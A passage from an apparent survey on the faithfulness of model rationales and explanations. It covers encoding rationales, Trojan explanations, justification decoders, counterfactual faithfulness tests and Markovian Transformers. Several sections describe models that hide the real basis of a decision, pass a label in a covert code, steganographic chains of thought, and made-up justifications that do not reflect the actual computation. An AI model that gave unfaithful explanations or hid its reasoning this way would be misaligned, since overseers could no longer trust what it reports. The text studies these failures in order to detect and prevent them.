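ROAR and a score that Puli and colleagues call FRESH both measure how well the label can be predicted from what the rationale leaves out, and a rationale scores best if nothing useful remains. This FRESH differs from Jain and colleagues' FRESH pipeline, which predicts from the selected words. Once the relevant coin is removed, the other two give no information about the label. The encoding rationale therefore gets the best possible score on both measures, although it conceals c.

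EVAL-X does better. As a score, it is the average log-probability that the true label receives from a predictor that knows only the values in the rationale. The values below follow from the coin example. The last column shows Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding:

| Coins shown | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |
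| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| a if c is heads, b if c is tails | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| c and the coin that matters | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Puli and colleagues prove that a rationale with the best possible EVAL-X score is never encoding, and in this example the complete rationale does score highest. But the encoding rationale scores higher than both of the simpler non-encoding ones. If a length limit allows only one coin, the rationale with the best EVAL-X score is therefore one that encodes. So none of the three existing scores reliably ranks non-encoding rationales above encoding ones.

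The penalty in STRIPE-X is a weight α times the mutual information between the label and Eᵥ, given the selected words. This mutual information measures how much the choice of words reveals about the label beyond what the words themselves reveal. In the coin example it is about 0.10 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), so the paper's weight of α = 20 lowers the score by about 2.04. Non-encoding rationales incur no penalty and always score at least as well as predicting without the input, which scores −0.69 here.

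Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough α ranks any non-encoding rationale above any encoding one. But the less a rationale encodes, the larger α must be, with no upper limit. With two equally common labels and α = 20, the proof guarantees the right order only if the encoded information exceeds about 0.035 nats, or 0.05 bits. Developers must also estimate the encoded information with trained networks, which is difficult when a selector can produce a vast number of masks.

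### What the other remedies leave open

In 2019, Yu and colleagues proposed complement predictors, which add a network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. Training the selector to make this network fail discourages it from leaving evidence out. Zheng and colleagues point out that the selector can still send its decision in code by passing on all the evidence together with the first one or two words of the review. The predictor can then read the code in those opening words and ignore the rest, and the longer rationale even makes the system look more reasonable.

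REAL-X prevents private codes more directly. It trains its predictor on random selections instead of the selector's choices, so the predictor cannot learn that a particular black pixel means "seven". But REAL-X still allows a dominant selector. The selector reads the whole input and is trained to make this predictor output the true label, so it can work out the label from one part of the text and then pass on other words whose ordinary meaning suggests the same label.

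Puli and colleagues found encoding in REAL-X when they allowed it to select only one part of the input. In one experiment, each picture had four patches, and the colour of the left-hand patches determined whether the upper or lower animal set the label. REAL-X always selected the relevant animal and left out the colour. In Jethani and colleagues' artificial data, where it could select several features, it always included the control-flow feature. So whether REAL-X encodes can depend on how short its rationales have to be.

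Holvoet instead penalises differences between the predictor's output and that of a fixed full-text classifier given the same rationale. Among the best runs on FEVER, this reduced the accuracy gap between the predictor and the classifier from 7 points to 1 when the system selected 20% of the text, but the gap grew from 3 points to 12 when it selected 10%. A dominant selector could also avoid the penalty, since a full-text classifier would probably treat "disappointed" as negative too.

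STRIPE-X can detect a dominant selector, but Puli and colleagues have used it only to score rationales and leave training with it to future work. They tried it on Llama 3, a large language model, using reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the two adjectives. The prompt asked Llama 3 to state the sentiment about the film and select every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the −0.69 that any non-encoding rationale would reach.

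## What can a justification written after the prediction show?

A selector can make a hidden decision before it picks any words, so some designers prefer systems that explicitly predict first and explain afterwards. The justification then cannot have caused the prediction, but it may still correctly describe what did.

### A text decoder beside the classifier

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, built an early system of this kind for natural language inference. They started from 570,000 pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and had people explain the correct label for each pair. For "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and "A man is touching a truck", the label is entailment and the explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it. The system works in three steps:

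1. A shared encoder turns the premise and the hypothesis into vectors u and v, and combines them into one feature vector, f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v].
2. A classifier reads f and outputs probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral.
3. A text decoder, or justification head, also reads f. It takes the label as its first word and writes the justification from there, one word at a time.

During training the decoder receives the correct label, and afterwards it receives the classifier's label. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

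L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_explanation

The explanation loss is summed over the words, so it is much larger than the label loss. At the trained model's average uncertainty per word (a perplexity of 10.58), a 12-word explanation has a loss of 12 × ln 10.58 ≈ 28, while guessing among three labels has a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Camburu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on validation data.

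The system labelled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, against 84.01% for the same classifier without a justification decoder. The classifier reads both sentences in full and receives nothing from the decoder when it predicts, so editing the justification cannot change the label. The decoder could have reduced accuracy only by changing the shared encoder during training, and the researchers chose their settings to avoid that. A version of the system that wrote the explanation before predicting the label was about two points less accurate.

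The justifications were often wrong even when the label was right. The system labelled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but Camburu and colleagues judged 34.68% of the justifications for those 80 to be correct, counting partial credit.

Explanations can still influence decisions through training. The label loss and the explanation loss both adjust the encoder's weights, and the classifier uses the encoder for every later prediction. Camburu and colleagues report that training on explanations improved the encoder's general-purpose sentence representations and helped on other inference datasets. In one of their experiments, a model that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right by exploiting accidental patterns, such as "nobody" appearing mostly in contradictions, but it got fewer than 7 of 100 explanations right. This suggests that training on explanations helped because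 the explanation loss led the encoder to keep information that such shortcuts don't use.

However, the classifier can ignore that information, so even a correct justification may draw on parts of f that did not affect the label. Camburu's later thesis leaves open how to check whether a generated explanation describes the decision.

### Do the label and the rationale share a basis?

Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests for this and applied them to T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. They trained it to write an answer followed by a rationale, for natural language inference and for two versions of CoS-E, a commonsense question set. They scored the rationales' quality automatically using two other models, subtracting the accuracy of one given only the question from the accuracy of one given both the question and the rationale.

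The first test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the input word vectors. If the label and the rationale come from related computations, label accuracy and rationale quality should drop at about the same noise level. On the version of CoS-E with three answer choices, accuracy fell most sharply between noise variances of 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. For example, when asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, T5 answered "have fun" with a sensible rationale up to a variance of 15, but wrote "a hamburger is a hamburger" at 20. The other datasets gave similar results.

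The second test, feature-importance agreement, measures whether the same input words matter for both outputs. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to find the words that most affected the label, masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of them, and retrained the model, as in ROAR. This lowered rationale quality more than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered most for the rationale also lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the words that mattered most for the label. The pattern held on all three datasets.

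T5 passed both tests, but they are easy to pass. Noise strong enough to wipe out the input will ruin any two outputs that depend on that input, even if they share nothing else. T5 also generates its answer first, so a word that changes the answer can change the rationale simply because there is a different answer to justify. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the two properties tested as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

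Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that the tests set only loose thresholds for how similar the two outputs must be. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, avoids both noise and retraining. It hides many different combinations of input words to estimate how much each word contributed to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two sets of contributions.

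In the view of Parcalabescu and Frank, CC-SHAP and all the earlier tests measure self-consistency, meaning agreement between a model's outputs, rather than faithfulness. An answer and an explanation could agree even if separate parts of the network produced them, or conflict even if they came from shared parts. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same 11 language models and five tasks, the results differed from test to test.

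### Changing the input and reading the new justification

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes tests for specific failures in justifications. The counterfactual test inserts a word or short phrase that changes the model's prediction, then checks whether the new justification mentions it. In one example, the model compared a description of a man in a black suit with the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit" and predicted "neutral". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the prediction to "contradiction", but the new justification, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention "blue".

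The input-reconstruction test builds a new input from the justification. If the stated reasons were enough for the original prediction, the model should make the same prediction from them alone. In one case, the model predicted neutral and gave the justification "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted entailment.

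Atanasova and colleagues tested four T5-based designs. The results below are for the one closest to a justification head, a joint model whose explanation depends on the predicted label. The ComVE task is to identify which of two sentences contradicts common sense.

| | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs where an insertion changed the prediction | 63.84% | 56.81% | 58.10% |
| Share of those where the justification left it out | 48.63% | 85.58% | 73.84% |
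| Counterfactual failures, share of all inputs | 31.05% | 48.62% | 42.90% |
| Inputs that could be reconstructed | 44.87% | – | 100% |
| Reconstruction failures, share of all inputs | 7.8% | – | 40.3% |

The 7.8% for e-SNLI looks low mainly because the test could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs. Among those it did rebuild, about 17% failed.

These percentages don't measure how often justifications are false in ordinary use. The counterfactual test searches for failures by inserting words at four positions. At each position it tries up to four candidates from a trained editor and as many random ones, so a longer search would probably find more failures. An insertion might also change the prediction indirectly, by making the model rely on other words already in the input. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to be rare. The reconstruction test has a different weakness,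 because a justification may leave out context that its reader already has.

Passing the counterfactual test proves little, because a justification that repeated the whole input would mention every inserted word. Siegel and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no check with a correlation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes their test as measuring whether explanations mention the insertions that affect the prediction most.

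In another of the four designs in the same experiments, a separate model writes the explanation first, and the predictor reads it together with the input. This design's counterfactual failure rates were 35.63%, 59.04% and 48.70%, all higher than those of the joint model in the table. Writing the explanation before the prediction therefore did not make it a more complete account of what changed the prediction.

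### Predict, select, verify

Jacovi and Goldberg restrict the justification to words from the input, so that the predictor can be run on it as a check. In their predict-select-verify design, the predictor makes a prediction from the full text, ŷ = mₚ(x), and the system accepts a highlight h only if the predictor gives the same result from the highlighted words alone, mₚ(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

They argue that a highlight can give users two different impressions. It may look like a summary made before the decision, containing everything the decision was based on, or like evidence for a decision already made. Predict-select-verify guarantees that the second impression is correct, because the system selects the words after the decision and they are sufficient for the predictor to reach the same decision. The selection doesn't reduce accuracy, because the predictor makes its decision from the full text.

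According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a select-then-predict system guarantees neither reading, since its selector may have made a hidden decision. This is slightly too strong, because the predictor does predict from the selected words alone. But in a Trojan explanation, those words may be sufficient only because they act as a code.

Predict-select-verify does not guarantee that the highlighted words caused the decision. Suppose the full-text predictor labels the review about Iran negative, but would label it positive if "Iran" were "Hawaii", and also outputs "negative" when it reads only "disappointed". The highlight "disappointed" then passes verification, even though the label for this review depended on "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg say that their design makes dominant selectors impossible, and the selector indeed cannot affect the decision, but it can still highlight a harmless word and leave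 out the embarrassing one.

Many highlights can pass the check for a single decision, including trivial ones such as "nice" in the review of the book holder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points to a similar difficulty for explanations of already trained models in general, which can be arbitrary even when they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg narrow the choice by asking why the predictor chose class c instead of another class ĉ:

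1. The user picks the alternative class ĉ and highlights words h that seem to support it.
2. The predictor reads only h. If it does not output ĉ, it disagrees with the user about what those words indicate.
3. If it does output ĉ, a search finds the fewest extra words that, added to h, bring back the original class c.

They also describe an automatic version, in which step 1 uses the longest highlight that makes the predictor output ĉ. In one example, a classifier labeled a Business news item headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit" as Science/Technology. Given only the body of the article, the classifier correctly output Business. Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed the output back to Science/Technology.

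Jacovi and Goldberg have three uses in mind, and this example can serve for all of them:

- **Dispute.** A user who objects to the classification might say that the classifier misread the body of the article. The check proves otherwise, since the body alone leads to Business. If it had led to another class, the objection would have been justified.
- **Debug.** A developer learns which words steer the classifier away from the correct class, and can look for similar errors in other headlines.
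- **Advice.** A reader who doesn't know the right category can judge whether "Users" is a good reason to overrule the rest of the article, and trust the classifier more or less accordingly.

In each case the user learns how the predictor responds to fragments. To find out whether "Users" was necessary for the original decision, the user would have to delete it from the full article and run the predictor again. The classification might well stay the same, because "Siemens" and "Cell" would still be in the headline.

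### Should the rationale come first?

Zheng and colleagues object to predict-select-verify on two grounds. They think rationales should precede the prediction. The selector should act as an "unbiased evidence collector" that highlights everything relevant, and the predictor should then weigh that evidence. They also point out that the contrastive procedure runs the predictor on text with words masked, so it has the same out-of-distribution problem as deletion tests.

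Jacovi and Goldberg's training method only partly answers the second objection. Their predictor is BERT, which learned language by filling in masked words, and they include randomly highlighted texts when training it for the task. Its training therefore covers random fragments, but the contrastive procedure searches for fragments that produce a particular output. A 20-word text has about a million possible highlights, so even if the predictor behaved oddly on only one in a thousand, the search would have about a thousand odd ones to find. This problem is less likely with a short highlight that a user chooses by hand.

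The first objection is weaker in practice. Putting the rationale first helps only if the selector really collects evidence without deciding. Zheng and colleagues say that verifying this would require understanding the selector, which their experiments suggest people cannot yet do. Jacovi and Goldberg would accept a selector that summarises the text with no access to the task, but they know of no current model that has one. Until someone builds one, predict-select-verify has the advantage that users can check its more modest claim. However, people who raise the objection want a rationale that the decision actually depended on, and predict-select-verify does not provide that.

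### Training justifications to fit the model's behaviour

Recent work tries to make justifications more accurate by training the models that write them. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, start from a minimal requirement, that an explanation should favour the model's answer over the opposite answer. Their score, PEX, is the change in the log-odds of the answer a when the model reads the explanation e along with the question q:

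PEX = log [P(a | q, e) / P(not a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(not a | q)]

If a model gives a hotel review an 80% probability of being fake, and 70% after reading its own explanation of why the review is fake, the score is ln(7/3) − ln 4 = −0.54. The negative score means the explanation made the model less confident in the answer it was meant to support. Zhao and Daumé found negative scores for 62% of explanations from Yi-1.5, 75% from Llama 2 and 86% from Mistral. These rates may be somewhat inflated, because the models had learned to classify reviews without explanations and any added text might have made them less certain.

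They then sampled up to 80 explanations for each prediction and trained the models to prefer high-scoring explanations to low-scoring ones. Average scores rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, though three remained below zero. Part of the gain could come from stating the answer more bluntly. In the paper's example, the improved explanation opens with "The review is truthful for the following reasons", which could raise the score without adding a reason.

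A second experiment avoids this problem. A student model learned to imitate the original model's predictions from 10 or 20 examples with explanations, then predicted the original model's answers on new reviews without explanations. The training examples already included the answers, so an explanation that only repeated them would not help. On Amazon reviews classified by Yi-1.5, the student's F1 was 67.8 when trained without explanations, 75.5 with ordinary ones and 85.2 with improved ones. Across all six combinations, F1 was 1.5 to 9.7 points higher with the improved explanations than with the ordinary ones. The explanations therefore contained some information about how the model decides, but the method evaluates a whole system and cannot show whether any single explanation is accurate.

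*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures a similar benefit on individual questions. Other models predict how the original model will answer variations of a question, with and without seeing its explanation. The difference in their accuracy is the explanation's "simulatability gain".

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, train a model to explain its predictions using measurements of its own behaviour. They redact each word of a text in turn to find the one whose redaction most reduces the probability of the predicted label, then train the model to name that word after it has answered. On sentiment classification with a seven-billion-parameter model, redacting the named word changed the prediction in 12.0% of cases before training and 30.0% after. This is close to the method's limit,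 because redacting the word measured as most influential changed only 34.2% of predictions in a sample of training texts. Training on correct labels alone did not produce a similar gain, and classification performance did not change significantly. Results got worse for a few combinations of task and explanation style.

The model can also justify its answer by rewriting the input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has ten open models make a prediction and then edit the text as little as possible to change that prediction. Anyone can check whether an edit works by running the model on the edited text. Doi and colleagues found that training helped here too, raising the share of one-word edits that worked from 30.3% to 59.5% for their 13-billion-parameter model on sentiment.

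### Do models learn to report on themselves?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that models can make some use of access to their own internal states, although a model might also learn to write better justifications merely by imitating its training examples.

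In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations match its current behaviour or the behaviour described in its training data. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions containing a hint and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. The training explanations described the original model, but training also changed the model's answers, so some explanations no longer applied. A penalty limited how much the answers changed. On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the answers changed more, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

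Guo and colleagues also copied internal activations from one question into another and measured how far this shifted the answer and the explanation. The two shifts correlated at 0.89 across positions in the network, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. This is better evidence of a shared basis than the noise test on T5, because they intervened on the internal states themselves. The result fits the graph in which the answer and the rationale have a common cause. But it is narrow, because Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single task with one type of cue, and the explanation was a short forecast, not an open-ended account of reasons.

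*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains a model's stated rules and its responses to agree, by changing either one. The model writes a rule for how it handles a type of request, such as requests for hate speech, and separately responds to a request of that type. Language-model judges score whether the response follows the rule, and reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward. When training changed only the rules, another model's accuracy in using them to predict refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When training changed the responses to fit the rules, failures on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, without a substantial increase in refusals of harmless requests.

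In that second direction, a self-description affects later decisions only through the weights. The rule is not in the model's input when it responds to a request, so editing the rule after training would not change the response.

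## Can a free-text explanation be made the only route to the answer?

A select-then-predict system blocks the direct path from input to answer by passing only some of the input's words to the predictor. A free-text rationale can block it too, if a second model has to predict from the rationale without seeing the input. Camburu and colleagues built such a system for natural language inference alongside their justification decoder. One network reads the premise and the hypothesis and writes an explanation. A separately trained network reads only the explanation and predicts entailment, contradiction or neutral.

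This works only if an explanation shows which label it supports. Most explanations in e-SNLI do. Given the human explanations for the test pairs, the second network predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time. But an explanation can fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

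With machine-written explanations, accuracy was 81.59%, or 81.71% when the writing network had attention over the individual words of both sentences, compared with 83.96% for the version that predicted first. Camburu and colleagues judged 49.8% of the explanations correct without attention and 64.27% with it, against 34.68% for the version that predicted first. They take this as a reason to trust that a correct label has the right reasons behind it. However, the order of the steps may not fully explain the improvement, because they trained and tuned the explain-first networks purely to write good explanations but tuned the predict-first system for label accuracy.

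### One explanation for each label

In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argue that the explain-first design still resembles a justification written after the decision. Like Wiegreffe and colleagues, they think the network that writes the explanation must first predict the label implicitly. They add that explanations for different labels tend to have different forms. For example, many explanations for the neutral label follow the pattern "Just because X doesn't mean Y". Camburu and colleagues had annotators redo the 11% of explanations closest to such templates, but clear differences in form remained. A predictor can therefore infer the label from the form without using the stated reason, much as it can infer a label from which words an extractive rationale selects.

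Their own system, NILE (Natural-language Inference over Label-specific Explanations), makes the writing networks argue for every label:

1. Three copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, each learn from the human explanations for one label.
2. For a new pair of sentences, each copy writes an explanation for its own label, whether or not that label is right.
3. A separate classifier scores the explanations, and the label with the highest score wins.

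All three forms of explanation are always present, so the form no longer reveals the answer, and the classifier has to determine which explanation is true. A false explanation can also be useful. For example, "A dog is a cat", when given in support of entailment, is evidence for contradiction.

Kumar and Talukdar trained the systems on SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and also tested them on MNLI, which covers other kinds of text:

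| System | What the classifier reads | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Both sentences | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Explain-then-predict | One explanation | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| NILE, best version without the sentences | Three explanations | 88.1% | 61.3% |
| NILE, best version with the sentences | Both sentences and three explanations | 90.9% | 72.9% |

Predicting the answer from the explanations alone lowered scores by 3.4 points on SNLI and 18 on MNLI. Adding the input sentences back recovered most of the loss, but it also let the model bypass the explanations.

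Kumar and Talukdar found that the classifier could exploit this path by recognising from an explanation's form that it argued for entailment, then checking the two sentences for entailment without using the explanation's content. Deleting the explanations did not expose this, because the classifier scores each label through its explanation and gives all three labels the same score when the explanations are missing. Accuracy therefore fell from 91.6% to 33.8%, about the level of guessing. When each explanation was instead replaced with a random one for the same label, accuracy fell only to 88.1%, which showed that the classifier needed an explanation of the right type but hardly needed it to be about the right sentences.

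Kumar and Talukdar then added training examples that combined sentence pairs with explanations from other pairs, and trained the classifier to give these examples low scores. Replacing explanations at random now reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%. They acknowledge that this result does not rule out other shortcuts, since they had trained the classifier against this one.

### Good explanations that are not enough

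Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the stricter design, in which the predictor never sees the question, on commonsense questions as well as on e-SNLI. They used separate copies of T5 to write rationales and to predict from them. The predictors learned from human rationales. The first column of results follows from their accuracy and rationale-quality scores:

| Dataset | Input alone | Human rationale alone | Human rationale and input | Machine-written rationale alone |
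|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95% | 97.67% | 98.72% | 89.11% |
| CoS-E v1.0 (three choices) | 69.16% | 84.84% | 90.42% | 53.47% |
| CoS-E v1.11 (five choices) | 61.75% | 68.63% | 80.84% | 45.45% |

On CoS-E v1.11, the predictor scores 12 points lower when it is given a human rationale without the question, and another 23 points lower when a model writes the rationale. The complete pipeline then scores 16 points below a model that answers the question directly.

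A good explanation may not be sufficient if the predictor can't see the question. In the hamburger example, the question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This makes sense to someone who knows the question, but a predictor that sees only the rationale and the choices has to guess it. If the question had been how the hamburger tastes, "tasty" would be the right answer, and the rationale would do little to rule out "have fun".

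The e-SNLI annotators were told to write explanations that made sense without the two sentences, which is probably why the human rationales in that dataset lose only one point. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that collecting explanations this way makes them sufficient but makes the task less natural.

The loss from machine-written rationales has a different cause. Human annotators knew the correct answer when they wrote, so a predictor trained on their rationales learns to rely on them heavily. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues measured this in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (2022), using a predictor that saw both the question and the rationale. On ECQA, another set of five-choice commonsense questions, it answered 33.8% correctly without rationales and 94.5% with human ones. When it received rationales written by GPT-2, accuracy fell to 25.3%, worse than with no rationale.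 Further training on GPT-2's rationales raised accuracy to 46.0%, presumably because the predictor learned when not to follow them.

These results come from small models that wrote poor explanations, so they are weak evidence about what a current language model would lose. Withholding the question from the predictor is a more lasting problem, because even a perfect explanation model would have to put everything the predictor needs into the text. The pipelines trained their explanation models only to imitate human explanations.

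### The Markovian Transformer

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, train a language model to write explanations that are enough to answer from. The name comes from Markov processes, in which the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the chain of thought. The results below are from the paper's 2026 version, which mainly uses Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model.

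The same model both writes and answers:

1. The model reads the question q and writes a rationale r of limited length, from 50 to 150 tokens (words or parts of words) depending on the task.
2. The system removes the question.
3. The model reads r afresh and assigns a probability to the correct answer a.

The reward compares this probability with what the untrained model achieves in the same way. Let p be the model in training, p₀ a frozen copy of the original model, and r₀ a rationale that the frozen copy wrote for the same question. Then

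reward = ln p(a | r) − ln p₀(a | r₀)

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.60 after the new rationale and 0.05 after the old one, the reward is ln 12, or about 2.48. The reward does not depend on whether the rationale looks like a human explanation.

Gradients cannot pass back through the words of a rationale any more than through a mask, so Viteri and colleagues also use REINFORCE, but with an extra term:

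∇E[reward] = E[reward × ∇ln p(r | q) + ∇reward]

The first term makes the model more likely to write rationales with high rewards. The second changes how the model uses a rationale, raising the probability of the correct answer given the one it has just written. The second term would be zero if a fixed judge supplied the reward, but here the reward depends on the weights being trained.

In practice, the model writes several rationales for the same question, and the system rescales their rewards to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Suppose four rationales give the correct answer probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Their rescaled rewards are about 1.29, 0.57, −0.57 and −1.29, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. The comparison with the frozen model has no effect here, because it subtracts the same number from all four rewards and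 the rescaling then removes their mean.

The frozen model still matters through a penalty for drift:

penalty = 0.1 × D_KL(p(r | q) ‖ p₀(r | q))

D_KL measures how far the model's distribution of rationales has moved from the original model's. It grows when the model favours texts that the original would rarely write. Viteri and colleagues include it partly to discourage the model from inventing a code. Without something like it, training on the writing and reading terms could settle on any string of words that both halves of the process treat as meaning "108".

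### What removing the question costs

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a matched model that still saw the question when it answered. The tasks are school-level mathematics problems (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), short arithmetic stories (SVAMP) and sums of fifteen numbers:

| Task | Before training | Question removed | Question visible | Difference |
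|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | −6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | +1.3 |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | −13.2 |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | −1.0 |
| Sums | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | +1.0 |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% | −3.6 |

MMLU and GSM8K account for the whole average loss of 3.6 points, and the two models score about equally on the other three tasks. Only the differences on MMLU and GSM8K are larger than the uncertainty in the scores, which is about 2.5 points either way for those two tasks and over 5 for SVAMP. One possible reason for the loss on MMLU is that its questions can contain long passages as well as four options, which leaves little room for reasoning in 150 tokens.

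Some of the loss may come from the training recipe rather than the missing question. When Viteri and colleagues left out the term that changes how the model reads, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 62.2%, close to the 63.3% of the model that sees the question, but accuracy on the sums fell from 98% to 81%. Leaving out the usual rescaling of rewards raised accuracy on MMLU to 62.8%. Picking the best recipe for each task after seeing the results gives the design an advantage, since the matched model had only one recipe. Still, these scores show that a model without the question can do better on GSM8K and MMLU than the main comparison suggests.

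Training does not always succeed. Qwen3 4B, a smaller model, improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but reached only 0.5% on the sums. None of these experiments used a leading reasoning model or a rationale longer than 150 tokens, so they don't show how much the design would reduce performance on problems that need thousands of words of reasoning.

### Reasoning, a hidden code or a copied answer?

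Viteri and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the text matters. In the first test, they corrupted the rationales by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end, then compared how much accuracy each model lost. The model that couldn't see the question lost more on four of the five tasks: 25.0 points more on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On the fifth task, the sums, it lost 1.5 points less.

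They interpret this as stronger causal reliance on the text, which is correct but close to guaranteed, because only a model that can still see the question can use it when the rationale is damaged. Corrupting the rationale would also destroy a hidden code or a copied answer, so the test cannot show what the text contains.

On GSM8K, cutting off the end of the rationale produced the largest difference between the models, 10.5 points, compared with 4.4 for cutting off the beginning. The published GSM8K example fits this pattern. The question is how much more a 120-pound frog weighs than one a tenth of its weight. The rationale calculates 120 / 10 = 12 and 120 − 12 = 108, then states the answer, 108, in its last sentence. A model can copy that last number without following the calculation.

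On ARC-Challenge the pattern was reversed. Cutting off the beginning produced a difference of 43.9 points, and cutting off the end produced one of only 6.9. This would make sense if the rationales tended to name the answer first and then support it, but the figures compare two models and do not directly measure where either one puts its answer.

The second kind of evidence is that the rationales transfer to other models. Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's GSM8K rationales to Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, none of which had taken part in the training. The probability that these models gave to the correct answer rose as Llama's rewards rose. The researchers argue that GPT-2 is too weak to decode sophisticated steganography (messages hidden in ordinary-looking text), so the rationales must express their reasoning in natural language.

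The result does count against a purely private code. If Llama had learned that an odd choice of adjective meant "108", GPT-2 would have had no way to learn that. But several other things could be in the text:

| What the rationale might contain | Would GPT-2 find the answer more likely? |
|---|---|
| Only a code that Llama learned in training | No |
| A code alongside some ordinary information | Yes, but less than Llama |
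| A plain statement of the answer | Yes |
| Correct steps followed by the answer | Yes |
| A made-up justification followed by the answer | Yes |

GPT-2 is poor at mathematics, so its improvement is better evidence that the text states the answer openly than that it contains useful reasoning. A stronger test would remove every statement of the final answer and check whether other models could still work it out from the remaining steps.

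The penalty for drift does not solve the problem either. It discourages strange text, but "The answer is 108" is an ordinary sentence. It may even encourage a model that already has the answer to surround it with normal-looking steps.

Viteri and colleagues' main argument against copying is that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to solve a hard problem while reading the question and needs the rationale for the remaining work. This is convincing for the sums. One trained rationale goes through fourteen running totals, from 1 + 47 = 48 to 683 + 78 = 761, and each one makes the next easy to compute. The argument is weaker for a multiple-choice science question, which a model may well be able to answer as soon as it has read it.

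The length limit doesn't prevent copying in these tasks because the answers are shorter than the rationales. It matters more in another experiment, where the model reads 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, writes a 50-token rationale, and has to predict the article's next 100 tokens from that rationale. In the published example, the trained rationale is largely a shortened copy of the article. This summary is useful for the prediction, but it is not a chain of reasoning.

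Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could compute the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that happens to be correct. They claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it has "full faithfulness".

### Closing the direct path part of the way

Removing the question and reading the rationale afresh is the strictest way to close the direct path from the question to the answer. Wang and colleagues' CASE method keeps the question but blocks the model from attending to it while answering. They prove that the answer then depends on the question only through the internal states at the positions of the reasoning text and any part of the answer already written. But the model computed the states for the reasoning text while it could still attend to the question. The state at a word like "therefore" could contain a number from the question, or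 even the answer, that appears nowhere in the text. The bottleneck is therefore the text plus these hidden states, which a person reading the reasoning cannot see.

*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) has a similar name to Viteri and colleagues' system but a different purpose. It splits long reasoning into chunks and clears the context after each one, so that compute grows only linearly with the length of the reasoning. Each new chunk starts from the original prompt and a short piece of the previous chunk, so the model can still answer directly from the question without relying on its reasoning.

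Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the path open in use but discourage the model from learning to rely on it. They ask three things of a chain of thought C that links a prompt P to an answer A:

- **Sufficiency:** C leaves little uncertainty about A, so H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness:** once C is known, P adds almost nothing about A, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
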